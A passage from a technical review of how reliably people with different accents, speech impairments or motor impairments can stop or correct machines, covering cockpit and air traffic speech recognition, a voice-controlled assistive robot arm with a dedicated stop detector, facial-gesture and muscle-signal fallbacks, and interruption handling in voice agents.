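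The same F-35 pilot reported pressing the wrong part of the touchscreen, the alternative to voice, about 20% of the time in flight, most often because turbulence or g had jostled the finger. Gilmore (2013), in *F-35A Ready For Training Operational Utility Evaluation (OUE)*, had already told the Pentagon that the touchscreen controls for radios and navigation needed improvement, after four experienced pilots trained on an early version of the aircraft. Voice was meant to make both tasks easier. If hard manoeuvres interfere with both speech and touch, each is a poor fallback for the other when a pilot is most likely to need one.

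### Weather phrases in a light aircraft

Private pilots are more likely to use commercial speech recognition software than a purpose-built military system. In *Automated Speech Recognition Technology to Support In Flight Weather-Related Communication*, Huang and Pitts tested whether commercial software could help these pilots get weather information hands-free. They compared seven set-ups, including products from Google and Microsoft and two versions of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, one with voice training and one without.

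In a quiet laboratory, 30 fluent English speakers recorded 35 weather phrases, such as "show convective SIGMET" (a SIGMET is a warning of dangerous weather). Huang and Pitts then mixed in noise from a real cockpit at several fixed levels. They counted a phrase as correct only if the software got all of it right.

The best set-up, Dragon with voice training, recognised 72% of the phrases. Without this training, which speaker-independent systems had dropped, it recognised 54%. These averages exclude the noisiest recordings, in which the noise was louder than the speech, because none of the seven set-ups recognised any phrases in them.

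DynaSpeak had done much better with pilot 7, getting 94% of the commands entirely right even though the pilot's speech at 3 g was also weaker than the noise. The two studies measured noise differently, but DynaSpeak's fixed grammar probably helped a lot. General-purpose software has to consider almost any English sentence and may never have been trained on the word "SIGMET". An override that needs only one or two distinctive words should be easier to recognise than either set of commands, if the software listens specifically for those words.

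Accuracy also varied with accent. Averaged across the seven set-ups, it was about 50% for speakers from both the northern and southern United States, 41% for those from Latin America and for a combined group from Britain, Australia and South Africa, and 38% for those from India and East Asia. Huang and Pitts suggest that developers had built the systems around American speakers. This would explain why the combined group, most of whom presumably grew up speaking English, did no better than the Latin American group.

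This is better evidence of an accent gap than the differences among the OV-10A pilots, because every voice had the same noise levels added. Huang and Pitts describe the effect as relatively small, and noise and the choice of software mattered more. Still, the average set-up failed on 62% of phrases spoken by East Asian speakers, compared with 50% for Americans. The exact figures are uncertain because the groups averaged only five people. The participants also recorded their phrases in a quiet room, where they had no reason to raise their voices as they might in a noisy cockpit.

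### Training a recogniser on regional speech

In air traffic control, speech recognition is mostly used to transcribe radio conversations between controllers and pilots. The pilot still hears the controller directly, so a transcription error doesn't by itself block an instruction. Most studies of speech recognition in cockpits and air traffic control measured transcription or routine commands, such as those for radios, displays and weather. None of these tests included an emergency override, so the gaps they found are only in recognition.

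The largest gaps appeared in Singapore. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (Wee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's recogniser Whisper on air traffic recordings with Southeast Asian accents. The small version of Whisper had a word error rate of 122.55%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors, and Whisper sometimes outputs words during silences. Training the model on 37 hours of local recordings lowered the rate to 9.82%.

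Accent does not explain all of that difference. Wee and colleagues also tested the models on the ATCO2 dataset, which contains real radio traffic from several international airports, and the ATCOSIM dataset, which contains simulated traffic with German, Swiss and French accents. The table gives word error rates for three versions of the small model.

| Version of Whisper Small | ATCO2 | ATCOSIM | Southeast Asian-accented |
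|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 96.4% | 91.1% | 122.6% |
| Trained on ATCO2 | 42.5% | 54.3% | 70.4% |
| Trained on Southeast Asian-accented speech | 57.4% | 51.1% | 9.8% |

The released version was almost useless on all three datasets, so most of its errors must have come from features they share, such as rapid speech, radio noise and aviation jargon. Training on ATCO2 reduced errors on all three, but left the error rate on the Southeast Asian recordings 28 percentage points higher than on ATCO2 itself. Accent, local place names and recording conditions probably each account for some of that gap. A larger Whisper model trained on ATCO2 still had an error rate of 55% on the Southeast Asian recordings.

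The locally trained model recognised local speech very well. It also beat the released version on the other two datasets, but still got more than half the words wrong on both. Organisations that train a recogniser for their own staff may therefore end up with one that hardly works for visitors. Training on a new accent can also make recognition worse for other speakers. Wee and colleagues describe an earlier Airbus recogniser that made more errors on accents it had already been trained on after its developers added Chinese-accented speech.

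The 9.82% figure may be somewhat optimistic. The training and test recordings came from the same collection, and Wee and colleagues do not mention keeping each speaker's recordings in only one set. If some controllers appeared in both, part of the improvement would come from training on their voices, and a new controller could expect more errors.

A later project by the same Singapore air force unit had a higher error rate. *ASTRA* (Chew, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator built for training air traffic controllers, in which software plays the pilots. Existing recognisers had word error rates of up to 107.80% on Singaporean-accented aviation speech, and the locally trained one reduced this to 23.45%. Most of its training data was synthetic speech, and the developers also gave it a list of 200 words to favour, including local places and call signs.

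Recognition errors have more direct consequences in this simulator than in a transcript, because the simulated aircraft move according to the recogniser's output. If the recogniser misrecognised a trainee's correct order to stop climbing, the aircraft could keep climbing. The simulator also scores trainees on the accuracy of their radio calls, so a trainee with a less familiar accent might lose marks for the recogniser's mistakes unless an instructor checks.

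Other recent systems still make frequent errors on real radio traffic. In *ATCCaps* (2026), a version of Whisper trained on air traffic speech had word error rates of 14.85% and 20.02% on two datasets. Many of the remaining errors involved long call signs and place names. A call sign identifies the aircraft an instruction is meant for, so if software acted on the transcript, a wrong call sign could send a correctly recognised "stop" to the wrong aircraft.

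Training on many accents at once may be a better solution than building a separate recogniser for each region. For *Can YouTube Stream Recordings Improve Speech Recognition for Air Traffic Control?*, Wüstenbecker, Ohneiser and Kleinert collected more than 2,000 hours of video of hobbyists playing air traffic controllers in simulated airspace across 17 countries. They transcribed the speech automatically and used it to train a small recogniser. Its word error rate on ATCO2 was 21.1%, compared with 35.6% for earlier systems trained on smaller sets of human transcripts. The broader range of voices probably helped, but the larger amount of speech may have helped too, and it isn't possible to tell from one overall figure which accents benefited.

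Broad training also suits air traffic control because the controllers at an airport may have similar accents, but the pilots they talk to can come from anywhere. Wüstenbecker and colleagues checked a sample of their automatic transcripts by hand and found errors in 10.2% of the controllers' words and 18.3% of the pilots'. A recogniser trained only on local controllers would have had little exposure to many of those pilots' voices.

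## Stopping an assistive robot by voice, gesture or muscle signal

Some people who use wheelchair-mounted robotic arms have conditions that affect speech as well as movement. A speech recogniser may therefore miss their command to stop, and they often can't push the arm away if it does. This can happen even though the command may be only one word, which should be much easier to recognise than the call signs, place names and jargon used in air traffic control.

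Most users steer the arm with a joystick, moving the gripper along one axis at a time and switching modes to turn the wrist or close the gripper. Newer systems let them ask for a whole task in ordinary words. This saves effort, but the system then controls the arm's movements, so the user depends more on being able to interrupt it.

### How VoiceGuard separates stops from other commands

VoiceGuard, a prototype by Xiao and Cossovich, is a low-cost robotic arm beside a wheelchair tray. It handles task requests and stop commands through separate paths. To request a task, the user says "Hey Rudi". A small detector on a laptop then opens a connection to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cloud language model that receives the audio rather than a transcript. The model turns the request into a structured message with six fields. If the user asks to drink from the cup, the message lists the cup as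 the target and the mouth as the destination.

A rule-based program then runs five checks. The message must have the right format and name a clear target and destination. The task must be authorised, and the arm must have a trained routine for it. The arm must be ready, with the target in view and no interruption in progress, and the motion must stay within limits on speed, step size and reach. If the user says only "bring that", the system asks which object they mean. If a check fails for any other reason, the arm stays where it is. A message that passes all five checks goes to a second AI model, which moves the arm using camera images.

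A stop command skips all of these steps. Another detector on the laptop listens constantly for "stop" and "pause" and sends either command straight to the program that controls the arm. The user doesn't have to say the wake phrase first, and the command still works if the internet connection or the language model fails.

A keyword detector like this one checks how closely each short stretch of sound resembles the chosen word, rather than transcribing speech. This takes so little computation that a laptop can do it continuously, without sending anyone's conversation to the cloud.

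The direct path also saves time. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, saying "stop" similarly bypasses the robot arm's planning software, but a commercial service, AssemblyAI, has to transcribe the word first. That arm took an average of 1.41 seconds to stop, compared with VoiceGuard's median of 0.21 seconds. If both arms moved at an illustrative speed of 20 centimetres per second, the first would travel about 28 centimetres before stopping and VoiceGuard's about 4.

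The two teams may not have started timing from the same point. Xiao and Cossovich measured from the end of the word "stop" to the arm's last movement, so their figure excludes the time it takes to say the word. For someone who speaks slowly or struggles to begin a word, that time could easily be longer than the 210 milliseconds.

### Twenty stops by lab members

VoiceGuard obeyed all 20 "stop" commands in its test, each spoken while the arm was approaching its target. The rest of the system was less reliable, completing 16 of 20 deliveries and responding correctly to 55 of 60 other utterances, all spoken by the first author.

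Only lab members took part in these tests. Xiao and Cossovich plan to study how wheelchair users phrase requests and respond to clarifying questions, and that study is under ethics review. Their description of it doesn't mention stop commands, which would be the most important thing to measure for safety.

Twenty successes are also weak evidence of very high reliability, even for the people who took part. A detector that missed one stop in ten would catch 20 in a row about 12% of the time. The evidence for the other arm is weaker still, because its results list a single "stop" from each of three participants.

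Xiao and Cossovich also do not report how often VoiceGuard stopped when nobody had asked it to, so it is hard to tell whether the detector's threshold would be practical in a home with a television and several people talking.

The design doesn't appear to check who is speaking, so a caregiver can probably stop the arm too. This seems sensible for an override, since someone else can then step in if the user can't stop it.

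### How commercial services handle dysarthric speech

A robot that relies on general transcription may work far worse for some users than for others. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2026) tested eight commercial services in September 2025. Four were conventional recognisers, including AssemblyAI, and four were language models from OpenAI and Google that accept audio and might use context to work out unclear words.

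The recordings came from eight North American speakers with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a form of motor neurone disease. They wore head-mounted microphones in a controlled setting, and none of the services had samples of their voices to learn from. The table gives the lowest and highest word error rates among the services. Its last two columns combine the results from all eight, and the final one counts sentences with an error rate of 100% or more.

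| Severity of dysarthria | Speakers | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate | Sentences without errors | Sentences at 100% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% | 87.2% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% | 42.7% | 5.4% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% | 9.9% | 27.8% |

The leading services had error rates of about 1 to 2% for the two speakers with mild dysarthria, as low as their usual rates for typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every service had an error rate above 51%. Error rates also varied widely among the four speakers with severe dysarthria, averaging 49% across the services for one speaker and 78% for another.

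Context didn't help the language models with severe dysarthria. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most accurate service on mild cases, but AssemblyAI and OpenAI's older Whisper recogniser both did better on severe ones. One reason is that GPT-4o sometimes transcribed unclear English as fluent text in another language. It did this in 38 of the 284 severe recordings, and in one of them "Usually minus several buttons" became something like Welsh. A robot that searches the transcript for the English word "stop" wouldn't find it in such output.

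A short instruction to transcribe the English speech word for word reduced GPT-4o's error rate on severe dysarthria from 60% to about 55%, and a longer one reduced it to 53%. The same instructions did not reliably help Google's models and sometimes made them worse. Newer models may well do better, but a developer would have to test them on dysarthric speakers to find out, because results on typical speech are a poor guide.

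### Why word errors are not missed stops

Alsayegh and Masood excluded every utterance shorter than three words, giving "stop" as an example, so these results don't mean that a person with severe dysarthria would fail to stop a robot half the time. They point out that systems for short commands often choose from a small vocabulary and may have a different pattern of errors.

A speaker with severe dysarthria said "They carried me off on the stretcher", one of the longer sentences, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed it as a long, rambling sentence that scored the maximum error of 100%. The output still contained "they", "me" and "on", so software searching for one of those words would have found it. GPT-4o turned "The misguided souls have lost their way" into "The soldiers have lost", which had a lower error of 57%, but a reader would have no reason to suspect that words were missing.

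A keyword detector has an easier task than a transcription service in one respect, because it only has to distinguish one or two words from everything else. Someone's "stop" might sound like "dop" to strangers, but if it sounds much the same each time, a detector could learn it. The task is harder in other respects, because a single word comes without context and "stop" has only one vowel among consonants that dysarthria tends to blur. A longer phrase such as "Hey Rudi" gives the detector more sound to analyze.

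The Mandarin wake-up word test by Gao and colleagues is probably a closer guide than the benchmark because it tested a detector on speakers with dysarthria. The detector's miss rates, before and after personalisation, were well below the benchmark's error rates for severe dysarthria, though the speakers, languages and tasks all differed.

Research on stuttering allows a more direct comparison between word errors and failed commands. Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, asked 91 people who stutter to record 121 voice assistant commands each. They ran the recordings through Apple's speech recogniser and then through software that maps each command to an action. For people with a severe stutter, the average word error rate was 49.2%, but the resulting action was wrong only 18.4% of the time. For people with a mild stutter, the two figures were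 4.8% and 4.9%.

Much of this difference comes from the type of error. Among 41 participants with moderate or severe stutters, 81% of the errors were extra words, often because the recogniser treated a repeated syllable as a separate word. Extra words do little harm if the software only has to detect "stop". Still, an assistant that gets nearly one command in five wrong would be an unreliable way to stop a robot.

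### Pauses, wake words and stuttering

Voice assistants can also fail people who stutter by cutting them off. Most assistants treat a pause as the end of a command, but a person who stutters may have a block, pausing or gasping before the next sound comes. In 2022, Lea and colleagues surveyed 61 people in the United States who stutter, and 25 said assistants cut them off often or always. One said that the pressure to avoid hesitating "creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse". An approaching robot arm could easily create more pressure than a smart speaker.

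The recordings supported these complaints. Apple had set its pause detector to cut off about 3% of commands from the general population, but the detector cut off 23.8% of commands from the 41 participants with moderate or severe stutters, and more than half for seven of them. Lea and colleagues then tried longer waits, each chosen using recordings from an earlier group of people with mild, moderate or severe stutters.

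| Setting of the pause detector | Commands cut off | Median delay after speech |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

A delay of two or three seconds is acceptable if it lets a user finish asking for the weather, but it's far too long for an emergency stop. A robot that used one pause detector for everything would therefore either cut off some users' requests or delay their stops. VoiceGuard's separate stop detector largely avoids this problem because it doesn't need to wait for the end of a sentence. However, a block on the first sound of "stop" would still delay the command, because no detector can respond to a word that hasn't been said yet.

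Wake words were another obstacle. Of the 61 people surveyed, 29 said that wake words worked for them often or always, 17 said sometimes and 8 said rarely or never. The rest had not used one. One participant called them "my biggest frustration" and wanted to choose a word that was easier to say. Letting users choose their own stop commands would be useful too, since people who stutter may find some sounds much harder than others.

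Twenty-seven participants had a device with a button they could hold down while speaking, and all of them found it useful. The button makes the wake word and the pause detector unnecessary. But many users of robotic arms would find it hard to hold down a button.

The survey describes the phones and smart speakers of 2022. Recognisers were already improving then and have improved a great deal since. Apple's 2017 recogniser had an error rate of 29.5% on recordings of stuttered speech, and its 2022 version had 19.9% on the same recordings. Adjusting the recogniser for stuttered speech and removing repeated words reduced the error rate further, from 25.4% to 9.9% for the 41 participants. This larger gain shows that work aimed at the people a system serves badly can help them more than years of general progress.

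### Small gaps between groups and the value of a stored voice

More recent work on wake words has found much smaller gaps, but it compared other groups of speakers. In López and colleagues' 2026 study of the Spanish wake phrase "OK Aura", the largest differences in accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.004 between the sexes, 0.013 between age groups and 0.009 between accents. The test included only 47 speakers, and one accent group had just four. The recordings had no labels for speech impairments, so the study can't show how well the detector works for people with dysarthria or a stutter.

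Groups with equal accuracy scores can also have unequal control, because the score combines missed and false detections. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 genuine wake phrases from each of two groups. It misses four from the first group and has no false alarms, while for the second group it detects all 100 but has four false alarms. Both groups score about 0.98, although only the first would have trouble stopping a robot.

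López and colleagues reduced the gaps by hiding random bands of frequencies from the detector during training, so that it would rely less on any one feature of the voice. They report that this cut the age gap by 84% and the accent gap by 40%, but the group scores they list imply reductions of about 60% and 3%. Much of the narrowing between age groups also came from a lower score for people aged 21 to 30, who had done best before, so the smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the lowest-scoring group gained much.

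Another approach gives the detector information about the user's voice. Labrador and colleagues did this for "Okay Google" and "Hey Google" by storing a numerical summary of a recording of each user saying the phrase. This barely reduced the average equal error rate, from 1.93% to 1.88%. The rate fell from 3.70% to 2.79% for children under 12 in India, but didn't improve for American speakers of all ages.

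This result and the much larger gain for Gao and colleagues' dysarthric speakers suggest that personalisation helps most when a voice is very different from the voices the detector was trained on. However, the methods differed. Gao and colleagues adapted the detector itself, which demands more of the user than recording a single phrase.

Personalised detectors can also fail when they lack a stored summary of the speaker's voice. When Labrador and colleagues removed these summaries, their detector's error rate rose to 39.5%. After they retrained it with the summary left out at random, the error rate was 2.03% without a summary and 1.85% with one. For a robot arm, this precaution would matter whenever a user's profile failed to load or a visiting caregiver without one had to shout "stop".

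A voice profile can also go out of date. Speech often gets worse over time in people with ALS, so a detector that works when they record their voice may miss more of their stop commands a year later. Regular tests with the user would reveal this, if someone remembers to do them.

### Facial gestures

People who can't rely on speech may be able to stop a robot with a movement. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) offers hypotheses for others to test about how well gesture recognition would work for disabled people. It predicts that recognition would work badly for people with tremors, spasms or missing limbs, a concern that also applies to hand signals for driverless cars. It also predicts that performance would change during the day as people tired or their medication wore off, and that people with almost no movement could be unable to use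 a system if gestures were the only option.

Facial gestures don't require hands, and an ordinary camera can capture them. The software estimates how strongly the user is making each of several standard movements, such as raising the corners of the mouth, and triggers a command when one is strong enough. But some people can't make the standard movements.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people with motor impairments for *AdaptaFace* and heard several versions of this problem. A man with a brainstem tumour said that, at his worst, half his face had been numb. A woman with spinal muscular atrophy found it hard to lift the corners of her mouth. Another woman, who had had a stroke, could get the software to respond only by exaggerating her expressions, which tired her.

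AdaptaFace lets people record their own gestures, such as pouting or closing one eye. The software represents each video frame as eight numbers, one per facial movement, and compares them with the recorded gesture. If the distance between the two sets of numbers is at most 0.5 for three frames in a row, the software counts it as a match.

AdaptaFace then slightly changes the camera image so that an existing recogniser detects one of its standard movements. The technique comes from research on fooling image recognisers. The software searches for the change that most increases the score for the desired movement, while keeping the change to each pixel below a small limit.

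Sixteen people with motor impairments, 14 of whom used wheelchairs, tested AdaptaFace at home on their own phones and computers. They used facial gestures to swipe, click and zoom, in sets of five repetitions, with both AdaptaFace and the ordinary recogniser. Overall, they completed 59.7% of the actions without AdaptaFace and 90.5% with it, though the gain depended on how they chose their gestures.

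| Choice of gesture | Completed without AdaptaFace | Completed with AdaptaFace |
|---|---|---|
| Preset gesture | 77.3% | 94.8% |
| Closest preset gesture, chosen by the software | 77.6% | 92.7% |
| User's own gesture, linked to a fixed standard movement | 27.9% | 82.4% |
| User's own gesture, linked to the closest standard movement | 55.8% | 91.9% |

The largest gains are partly due to the comparison, because the ordinary recogniser could not learn the users' own gestures. The first row is a fairer test because it covers movements that the recogniser already supports, and the failure rate there fell from 22.7% to 5.2%. Participants also rated their sense of control higher, at 4.27 out of 5 compared with 3.15.

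None of the tasks involved stopping a machine. A 5% failure rate may be acceptable for zooming in on a photo, but if it carried over to a robot, about one stop in 20 would be missed. The completion rate also excludes gestures that the software detected by mistake, which would matter for stopping a robot because people also press their lips together or close an eye without meaning to give a command.

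Zhang and colleagues used the same recogniser to design the image changes and to score the results. In a separate test on recorded video, the changes raised the share of images in which the desired movement registered from 32% to 76% when the same recogniser was used for both, but only from 24% to 27% when a different one scored the results. Developers who can change the robot's application could avoid the problem by letting a matched gesture trigger the stop directly, without altering any images. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a valid and possibly simpler option.

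The trial only admitted people who could make at least one facial or head gesture. Several participants wanted more than one gesture for the same command, and one liked to switch expressions when she got tired of one. A robot could accept any of several gestures as a stop command. Each extra gesture would give a tired user another way to stop the robot, but might also cause more false stops.

### Muscle and brain signals

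Electromyography (EMG) uses sensors on the skin to pick up the small electrical signals that muscles produce when they contract. Sensors in a wristband record signals from the muscles that move the hand and fingers. The user repeats a gesture, such as clenching a fist, and software learns its signal pattern. Because the sensors respond to muscle activity rather than visible movement, a faint contraction may be enough to register.

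The user still needs some voluntary control over the right muscles, and this varies even among people with the same diagnosis. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Freedom to Choose*, interviewed 12 people with upper-body motor impairments, four of whom had spinal cord injuries at nearly the same level of the neck. One had some wrist function, and another could extend one wrist. A third could use the biceps but had no fine control of either hand, and the fourth was paralysed from the shoulder down. A wristband might work for the first two, and an upper-arm sensor might suit the third better. The fourth would probably need a sensor on the face or neck, or a different channel.

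Spasms and tremors also produce muscle signals, which the software could mistake for commands. A false stop is usually safer than a missed stop command. The software could miss a stop command if a spasm hides the deliberate contraction, or if a tired muscle produces a signal too weak to match the original recording.

Brain-computer interfaces don't need muscle activity, so they could help people who can neither speak nor move. The most common non-invasive kind uses electroencephalography (EEG), in which sensors on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity. The user might imagine moving a hand, and software trained on earlier examples tries to recognise the resulting pattern of brain activity.

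EEG signals are very weak at the scalp, and blinking or clenching the jaw can easily drown them out. Software often has to combine several seconds of data before it can make a reliable choice, and some people never produce a pattern that it can recognise well. Li and colleagues cite a system that people with severe motor impairments used to select letters. Someone who picks the wrong letter can delete it and try again, but several seconds may be too long to wait for a robot to stop. A person frightened by the robot may also find it harder to concentrate on the right mental image.

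Muscle and brain signals differ so much between people that both methods usually need personalisation from the start. The review of input methods by Li and colleagues describes what people have used these signals for, but it doesn't give error rates or compare results before and after personalisation. The case for using them to stop a robot is therefore based on how they work, whereas facial gestures at least have a measured gain on other tasks.

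### Choosing a fallback for the same arm

For people with severe dysarthria, Alsayegh and Masood suggest combining voice with touch, switches or eye gaze. They also advise confirming recognised speech with the user before using it for anything critical to safety. Confirmation makes sense when the user asks the arm to fetch something, but if the user says "stop", the arm would keep moving until they confirmed the command. It would be safer for the arm to halt at once, even if the command was unclear, and then ask whether to continue.

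Restarting can be a problem too. The arm that relies on AssemblyAI stays still until the user says "okay", so someone whose "okay" the service can't recognise couldn't restart it by voice after any stop. A needless halt would be much worse for that person than for someone who can restart the arm easily.

The best fallback also depends on what the arm is doing. One of VoiceGuard's tasks is to bring a cup to the user's mouth. When the cup touches their lips, they may be unable to say "stop", and the cup may hide part of their face from a camera. A head switch or muscle sensor might still work.

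Another option is an arm that moves only while the user keeps giving a signal, such as holding down a switch or tensing a muscle. If the signal ends for any reason, the arm halts, so a user who has trouble with the control gets false stops instead of missed ones. But someone who tires quickly might never get a cup to their mouth, and a spasm could keep the switch pressed when the person is trying to let go.

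## Interrupting and correcting a voice agent in different accents

Voice agents are AI systems that carry out tasks through spoken conversation, such as changing an order or negotiating a price by phone. One fixed word can stop a robotic arm, but correcting a voice agent often takes words that its designers couldn't choose in advance. If an agent gets an amount wrong, the customer has to interrupt it, say the right amount and get it to act on the new figure. An agent that recognises the customer's accent poorly may stop talking as soon as the customer interrupts but still get the corrected amount wrong.

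### From an interruption to a changed action

When a user talks over a voice agent, which engineers call "barge-in", the software first has to detect the speech. It usually relies on a voice activity detector, which responds to the sound of speech without identifying words. *FireRedChat* (2025) measures how soon a system goes quiet after the user starts speaking, and how often background noise or another person's voice stops it by mistake.

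Listeners often say "uh-huh" or "ok" just to show that they are following. A voice agent should talk through these remarks, which linguists call backchannels, but stop for a real interruption. *SpokenUS* (2026) lists three reasons why users interrupt: to correct an error, to clear up confusion, or to save time once they have heard enough. Interruptions and backchannels are hard to tell apart, since "ok" can mean either "I'm listening" or "I accept". The best of the 14 systems compared in *TurnBench* (2026) detected 94.5% of interruptions, with a median delay of about one second.

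The system then has to recognise the words. Some agents use a cascade, where one program transcribes the speech, a language model generates a reply and another program speaks it. Others use a speech-to-speech model, which converts incoming audio to spoken replies without separate stages. Full-duplex agents can listen while they talk.

Finally, the correction has to change what the agent is doing. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request that software can execute. Before that point, the system only has to replace its interpretation. Afterwards, it may have to cancel or reverse an action, which is a separate decision from stopping its speech, so an agent could fall silent when a customer says "no, wait" and still send the order.

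### Interruption rules in Spanish phone calls

In November 2026, *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues) compared three agents that negotiated freight prices. Two were cascades built with the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit Agents. The third used GPT-Live, a full-duplex speech model from OpenAI. A program played the trucking company, using lines that one of the researchers had recorded.

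By default, Pipecat stops talking after 0.2 seconds of detected speech and LiveKit after 0.5 seconds, whatever the words are. GPT-Live handles this internally, and developers can't adjust it. To test these rules, the program let the agent talk for one second, then played a question ("Listen, does that include the tolls?"), a backchannel or nothing. Each agent took part in 15 such calls.

| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
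|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped for an interruption | 26 of 27 | 22 of 22 | 25 of 26 |
| Median time to stop | 0.34 seconds | 0.88 seconds | 1.24 seconds |
| Stopped for a backchannel | 26 of 28 | 21 of 22 | 20 of 29 |
| Stopped when nobody spoke | 0 of 28 | 0 of 22 | 13 of 29 |
| Took the backchannel as an answer on resuming | 10 of 26 | 5 of 21 | 1 of 19 |
| Deals registered without the trucker's acceptance | 5 of 12 | 7 of 13 | 1 of 10 |

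All three agents were easy to interrupt. GPT-Live also paused in nearly half of the checks in which nobody was speaking, so it probably would have paused anyway some of the times it seemed to stop for an interruption.

The cascades' simple rules led to very few missed stops but many false ones, which could cause harm. In one call, the trucker had asked for 18,000 pesos. The Pipecat agent began to offer a lower price, and the program played an "Ok" over it. The agent stopped, registered a deal at 16,500 and hung up just as the trucker's next line began. The trucker had heard only the beginning of the agent's message, but the agent's log contained the whole planned message, including a closing question about whether they had a deal. The language model treated "Ok" as the answer to that question.

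Developers can set both frameworks to ignore very short remarks by requiring a minimum number of words. Popoca Moran and colleagues didn't test this option, and they point out that the agent would then also keep talking when a user says only "no". A word minimum could also affect speakers unequally because, unlike a rule based on the sound of speech, it depends on how well the recogniser picks up words in each speaker's accent.

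Any correction depends on accurate speech recognition. In another scenario, the trucker said, "I was thinking eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred." The "five hundred" appeared in 2 of 13 Pipecat transcripts, 4 of 13 LiveKit transcripts, and all 13 GPT-Live transcripts. When the reply showed which amount the agent had taken from this line, Pipecat used the uncorrected 18,000 in 7 of 8 cases and LiveKit in 4 of 4, while GPT-Live used the corrected 18,500 in 7 of 7.

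The cascades' word error rates were only 6.0% and 4.9%, but they got about 13% of amounts wrong, compared with 2.9% for GPT-Live. Popoca Moran and colleagues recommend that the code for registering a deal should check whether the agent heard the final amount in full and whether the other side accepted it with more than a backchannel.

### What is known about interruptions by accent

The Spanish comparison used one person's voice, and the researchers left other accents to future work. There may be no published study yet of how often people with different accents succeed in interrupting or correcting a voice agent, though the closest results each cover part of the question.

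*Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (2026) scores how well systems take turns in conversation. The best system scored 0.07 lower with Indian-English speakers than with North American ones, while human listeners scored between 0.84 and 0.87 across groups. Most people would probably notice a gap of that size only over many exchanges, but a composite score can't show how many interruptions failed.

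In *IndicFDB*, Roy, Banga and colleagues (2026) played 300 synthetic interruptions in Indian English to six voice agents, and every agent responded to at least 99% of them. Any new reply longer than a second counted as a response, but the replies were also rated separately for relevance, and five of the agents scored above 4.8 out of 5. Indian English is therefore no obstacle to interrupting these agents when the voice is clear and synthetic, though the test included no other English accent for comparison.

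A speaker's accent may matter more when they correct a voice agent than when they only stop it. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), a French benchmark, describes interruption as the turn-taking task that depends most on language, because the system has to understand the new request as well as detect it.

Results for whole tasks fit this idea. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers phoned AI agents to return goods or change orders. When the customers had a range of accents instead of American voices, the share of retail tasks completed fell from 71% to 60% for OpenAI's agent and from 48% to 30% for xAI's. Google's agent barely changed, from 45% to 44%. An agent can thus be robust to accents without being very good, and one that does well with American voices can lose much of its advantage with others.

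Ray and colleagues used synthetic accents and call these findings indicative. The exact figures also look uncertain, because xAI's agent completed more tasks (39%) when they added noise and interruptions to the accents than it did with the accents alone.

### How recognition gaps have changed since 2020

Allison Koenecke and colleagues drew wide attention to unequal speech recognition with their 2020 study, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. Five commercial recognisers had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers in the United States and 19% for white speakers, as quoted in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026).

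In 2026, Ginjala and colleagues tested nine speech recognisers from three generations. The oldest, Wav2Vec2, turns sound into letters without a language model. OpenAI's Whisper learned from its training transcripts which words tend to go together. The newest systems pass the audio to a large language model already trained on text. This raised a concern that a model trained mostly on standard written English might "correct" other ways of speaking and so widen the gaps between speakers.

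The table gives word error rates for six of the nine. The figures by race and by accent come from different sets of recordings, both of people reading aloud.

| Recogniser | White | Black | US accent | Indian accent | African accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 26.3% | 41.6% | 16.4% | 25.2% | 23.3% |
| Whisper small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 11.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 13.0% |
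| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| Canary-Qwen | 4.9% | 11.7% | 5.8% | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Granite 8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 10.6% | 12.9% | 16.1% |

All nine speech recognisers had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The largest version of Whisper had almost no gap between Black and white speakers, and the small difference could be due to chance. Qwen3 had a much wider gap but still made fewer errors for Black speakers than Whisper did.

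The language models did not consistently widen the racial gap. Gaps between accents became fairly small in some of the newest systems. For example, Canary-Qwen's error rate was 1.4 percentage points higher for Indian accents than for American ones.

Whisper's largest version made more errors on Indian accents than its smallest, and about half of those errors were words the speaker never said. In one case it transcribed a sentence about an unpopular officer as "the 1st day of" repeated over and over. A customer whose correction was transcribed like that would have little chance of changing an order.

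Unlike these readers, people correcting a machine may hesitate, pause or talk over noise. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate noise, Qwen3's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian ones. When they inserted a silence a quarter as long as the recording, the smallest Whisper model's error rate increased about fourfold for African accents but hardly changed for Canadian ones. An accent gap that looks small in clean audio can therefore grow when someone pauses mid-sentence.

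### Accents in speech-to-speech models

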